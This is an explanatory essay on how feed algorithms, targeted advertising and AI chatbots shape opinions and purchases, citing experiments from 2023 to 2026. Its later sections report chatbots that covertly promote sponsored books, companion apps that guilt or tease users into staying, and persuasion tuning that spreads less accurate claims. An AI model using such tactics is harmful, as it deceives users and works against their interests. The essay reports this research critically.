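Two points is a small change in one person. But the researchers had no help from X, and the company could make a similar change for all its users at once. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last.

Longer experiments have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, in both directions, in a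 seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans in 2023. Switching to the chronological feed had little effect on opinions, as in the earlier study, but switching to the algorithmic feed moved people towards more conservative positions on some issues.

The researchers suggested that the difference arose because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If so, an experiment that turns off a feed people have used for years will miss much of the feed's earlier effect on them.

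### How much targeted advertising can do

The best-known evidence that advertisers can exploit personality comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They ran Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. For the largest campaign, they wrote one set of beauty advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts, and used the pages people had liked to find each group. People were about 50% more likely to buy when the advertisement matched their personality.

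The absolute numbers were tiny. That campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, questioned whether personality caused the difference. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw each advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. The matched advertisements may therefore have reached people who were already more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results, but only random assignment could have ruled out that explanation.

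Even a properly randomised experiment may not show whether an advertisement pays. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large experiments by American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of people. For the typical campaign, the range of plausible returns was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser might be unable to distinguish losing half its money from making a 50% profit. People's spending varies so much for other reasons that the effect of one cheap advertisement is hard to detect. The invented café could compare its signs fairly easily because it counted only whether people bought a coffee, but the comparison is much harder for a company that sells many different products.

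Targeting can be valuable to businesses even when its effects on individuals are weak. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, found that the typical cost of winning a new customer rose by about a third when Meta, which owns Facebook, chose audiences without data from other websites and apps. A small firm that sells left-handed scissors may be unable to afford advertising to everyone, and left-handed people may be glad to hear about its product. Advertising also pays for services that would otherwise have to charge their users.

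Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, found little sign that advertisements make Facebook less valuable to its users. They surveyed 53,166 people, including some from a group that Facebook had randomly chosen never to see advertisements. Users with and without advertisements wanted about the same payment, around $32, to give up the service for a month. This is good evidence that people will accept advertisements in return for a free service, but it doesn't show whether the advertisements led them to buy things they later regretted.

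### Different prices for different people

A company that can predict what somebody will pay may charge them more without persuading them of anything. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from a study of firms that help retailers set prices. The firms, which together had at least 250 clients, could use a person's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. The findings did not show how many shoppers had paid a price set for them individually.

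In a December 2025 investigation by Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was sometimes 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that it assigned prices at random and did not use personal data, which would make these A/B tests rather than individual pricing. It ended the tests later that month.

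Personalized pricing can also lower what a customer pays. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra used price experiments at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter to predict what different business customers would pay. Personalized prices would have raised profits by 19% over the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers would have paid less, but the others would have paid so much more that customers as a whole would have been worse off.

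Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Shoppers can then look elsewhere, but they can't tell from the notice whether their price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

### Rules on addictive feeds

Regulators have begun to challenge the designs that keep people scrolling. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It thought TikTok might have to change its recommender system and introduce effective breaks. The company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

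A narrower California law, passed in 2024, forbids companies from giving children feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the law violated free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it, because whether a feed expresses the company's own views depends on how its particular algorithm works. A system that only predicts what will keep a child watching may therefore get less free-speech protection than one that applies editorial judgement.

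American courts have also heard claims for damages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services, in a lawsuit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. Her lawyers focused on the design because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

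## AI that talks and sells: persuasion experiments and advertising in assistants, 2023 to 2026

A feed selects from existing posts and advertisements. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can compose a new message for each person because it runs on a large language model, software that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. Unlike a billboard, it can also answer objections. If someone says a pair of shoes is too expensive, the chatbot could explain that they last longer or suggest a cheaper pair. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, in which people describe their plans and worries in their own words. Some are also AI agents, systems that take actions for a user, and can make the purchase.

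### Where a seller's interest can enter

Suppose someone with sore knees asks an assistant to recommend running shoes. A shoe company's money could affect what happens next in four places:

- A labelled advertisement could appear beside the answer.
- The assistant could include the company's shoes among its recommendations because the company paid.
- The assistant could recommend the same shoes whoever paid, but write a glowing paragraph about the sponsor's pair and dwell on the drawbacks of the others.
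- An AI agent that the user has asked to buy the shoes could choose the sponsor's pair.

A user can recognise a labelled advertisement and ignore it, but they would have to know which products the assistant left out to notice a paid recommendation. Slanted wording is even harder to detect, because every sentence may be true. An agent that buys on the user's behalf may show them only a receipt and no comparison of products. Nourbakhsh's billboards most resemble labelled advertisements, because passers-by could tell they were advertising.

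### Persuasion on political questions

Most experiments on persuasion by language models measure opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model instructed to change their minds. A control group had no such conversation. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved participants' opinions about 8 points more than the control group's opinions moved.

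OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. For the newer GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers gave some models each participant's existing opinion and the reasons for it, and in other versions also used details such as age, gender and party. Nourbakhsh expected machines to learn which appeals work on each person, but this personalisation added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect on average, and no more than one point in any version.

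A method closer to the central software in *Robot Futures* did better. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. It made a small model that can run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The predictions used what the person had said so far, so the chatbot could adapt to each listener without a profile.

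The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A company that selects replies only for their effect on people will keep the false ones that work, just as a company that A/B tests its signs will keep one that exploits tired shoppers.

A smaller experiment at first seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people spend about ten minutes debating social and political questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

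When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than when two people debated without them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time. Its advantage without the details was too small to distinguish from chance, and the details did not measurably help human opponents.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The experiment still shows a well-informed GPT-4 beating people at a structured debate, but it can't establish how much of the advantage came from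 the information.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found clearer support for personalisation. Across studies with 1,788 people in total, messages ChatGPT matched to the reader's psychological profile influenced people more than unmatched ones. Even skilled persuaders may now be less persuasive than AI in written dialogue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

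The experiments by Hackenburg and Salvi and their colleagues relied on short conversations and on profiles that researchers supplied at the start. Neither let a system spend months trying different appeals on the same person and learning from their reactions. Testing the strongest form of Nourbakhsh's prediction would require a longer experiment of that kind.

### Steering a purchase

In these experiments, people reported changing their minds about subjects such as school uniforms but didn't spend any money, so the results don't show that a chatbot can sell products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested something closer to shopping in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would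 choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
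| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero for accuracy.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot that described every book neutrally made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to promote those books nearly tripled the share. Only 22% of the people who talked with the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported any bias.

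The warning and labels may have had some effect. The 5.7-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance, but with about 400 people in each group, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Even so, more than half of those who got the warning chose a sponsored book.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and tailored the descriptions to the reader. They also warned readers about the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than any others, including personalisation. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the associations do not show which tactics changed people's minds. Outright false claims were rare.

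Everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, so the chatbot only had to change which one they chose. That is much easier than getting someone who isn't shopping to buy something. In the personality-matched Facebook campaign, only one person in 8,000 bought anything. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Persuasion changed which book people chose but didn't noticeably increase how much they wanted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

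Nourbakhsh expected companies to gain this kind of influence by collecting data and running many tests, but these chatbots needed only a written instruction. A real seller might strengthen the effect by also matching products to people's tastes. However, the participants chose one inexpensive book that they did not pay for, and people may be more careful when they buy a phone or an insurance policy.

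Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a short request from the user, about thirty words or parts of words, removed the effect in every one. The paper cast doubt on whether educating users would solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. Users must also think to make the request, and most of the book shoppers noticed nothing wrong.

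### Keeping people in the conversation

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

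In five of the apps, 37% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving early, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described physically holding the user back. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies. The audit could not show whether the companies had designed these replies or the language models had learned them from training text.

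To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six scripted lines. When it gave an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment played a part.

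These results cover only time spent, not purchases or political opinions, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half. The tactic might still be profitable. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and said how they would react. The curiosity line made them no more likely to want to quit the app than a neutral reply did, but the line about grabbing the user's arm made them much more likely to want to quit. A company that tested these lines for their effect on time spent would keep the curiosity line, even though people recognised it as manipulative.

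The researchers gave everyone in a group the same line, so the experiment did not test whether an app could learn each user's weakness. It did show that one well-timed sentence could work on many people, and the curiosity line was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

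OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see advertisements, but those on more expensive plans do not. The system chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier advertisements. OpenAI labels each advertisement, separates it from the answer and says it does not influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not conversations. OpenAI excludes people it believes are under 18 and keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation and find out why they are seeing a particular advertisement, which is a small step towards the kind of machine Nourbakhsh wanted, one that people can question.

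Much of Nourbakhsh's loop is now in place. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that infers what a user wants over several messages, and an auction for the ad space. Advertisers can send purchase records back to OpenAI, as *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, and OpenAI's partners are exploring experiments that compare regions. OpenAI is also introducing a tool that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*.

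Matching a product to a conversation is different from learning that one user gives in to flattery and another to urgency. Someone planning a party may be glad to see an offer for groceries. These descriptions don't show that the system learns each person's weaknesses, although chat histories and purchase records would be useful for building one that does.

In September OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can talk with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. 최 reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The seller's interest can therefore openly shape the wording of a whole conversation. The nearest experimental comparison is the labelled chatbot in the book study, which still led 55.5% of people to sponsored books. However,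 that chatbot also recommended other sellers' books, whereas someone who talks with a shoe company's agent can expect to hear about that company's shoes.

### Paying for access and checking the promise

OpenAI argues that advertising lets it offer useful AI to people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the advertising business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in August, and says it supports a free service with more than a billion weekly users. People who dislike the advertisements can pay for a higher plan, or use the free plan without them and get fewer messages each day.

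The book experiment gives some support to the claim that advertising need not corrupt a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally, people chose the sponsored ones hardly more often than on a search page. If OpenAI keeps sellers out of ChatGPT's answers, as it promises, ChatGPT should influence purchases much less than the chatbots instructed to persuade.

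Users can't easily check that promise. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such a system is difficult without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust. That is weak evidence of independence, because most people in the book experiment did not notice even strong promotion.

Outsiders could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and count how often advertisers' products appeared in the answers. A difference would be a reason to investigate, though it might arise because the plans use different models. The comparison would miss sponsorship that affected every plan equally. An independent auditor with access to the instructions and logs could check far more.

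Anthropic decided not to put advertisements in Claude, its competitor to ChatGPT. In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, the company accepts that advertising pays for free services and helps people discover products. It promises that Claude will remain free of advertisements, with no sponsored links beside conversations, because it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests." This removes one motive for slanting Claude's answers. Users still have to trust the company to keep its promise, and a service without advertising income must pay for free use another way.

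### Agents that make the purchase

Personal agents can complete an entire purchase. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the company extended Dots to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, and that the agents can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

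An agent could protect its owner from much of what worried Nourbakhsh. It can compare fifty pairs of shoes without getting tired, and food advertisements won't make it hungry. But the owner may never see the 49 pairs it rejects. In the book experiment, people made the final choice themselves, so the results don't show how often a sponsored agent would buy the wrong thing. If the agent makes the choice, a company could favour a sponsor without persuading the customer. Nourbakhsh's question about who sets the machine's goals would then matter more than whether it had learned the customer's weaknesses.

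### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

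A separate ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too requires a serious distortion of behaviour and significant harm, which can build up over time. An app that used guilt to keep a lonely child talking every night might meet these conditions, but a line that keeps an adult talking for another 80 seconds probably would not.

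The requirement of significant harm excludes most ordinary selling. A chatbot that secretly steered someone to a sponsored novel would change their decision, but they would only end up with a slightly worse book. Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws also do not count as harmful manipulation in themselves. EU consumer law prohibits hidden advertising, so it could apply to an undisclosed paid recommendation even when the AI Act's ban did not.

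The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. The ban does not cover shops or streets. The operator of a billboard that reads shoppers' faces must tell them so, but the AI Act does not forbid the operator from changing the message when they look tired, unless the result meets the conditions for harmful manipulation.
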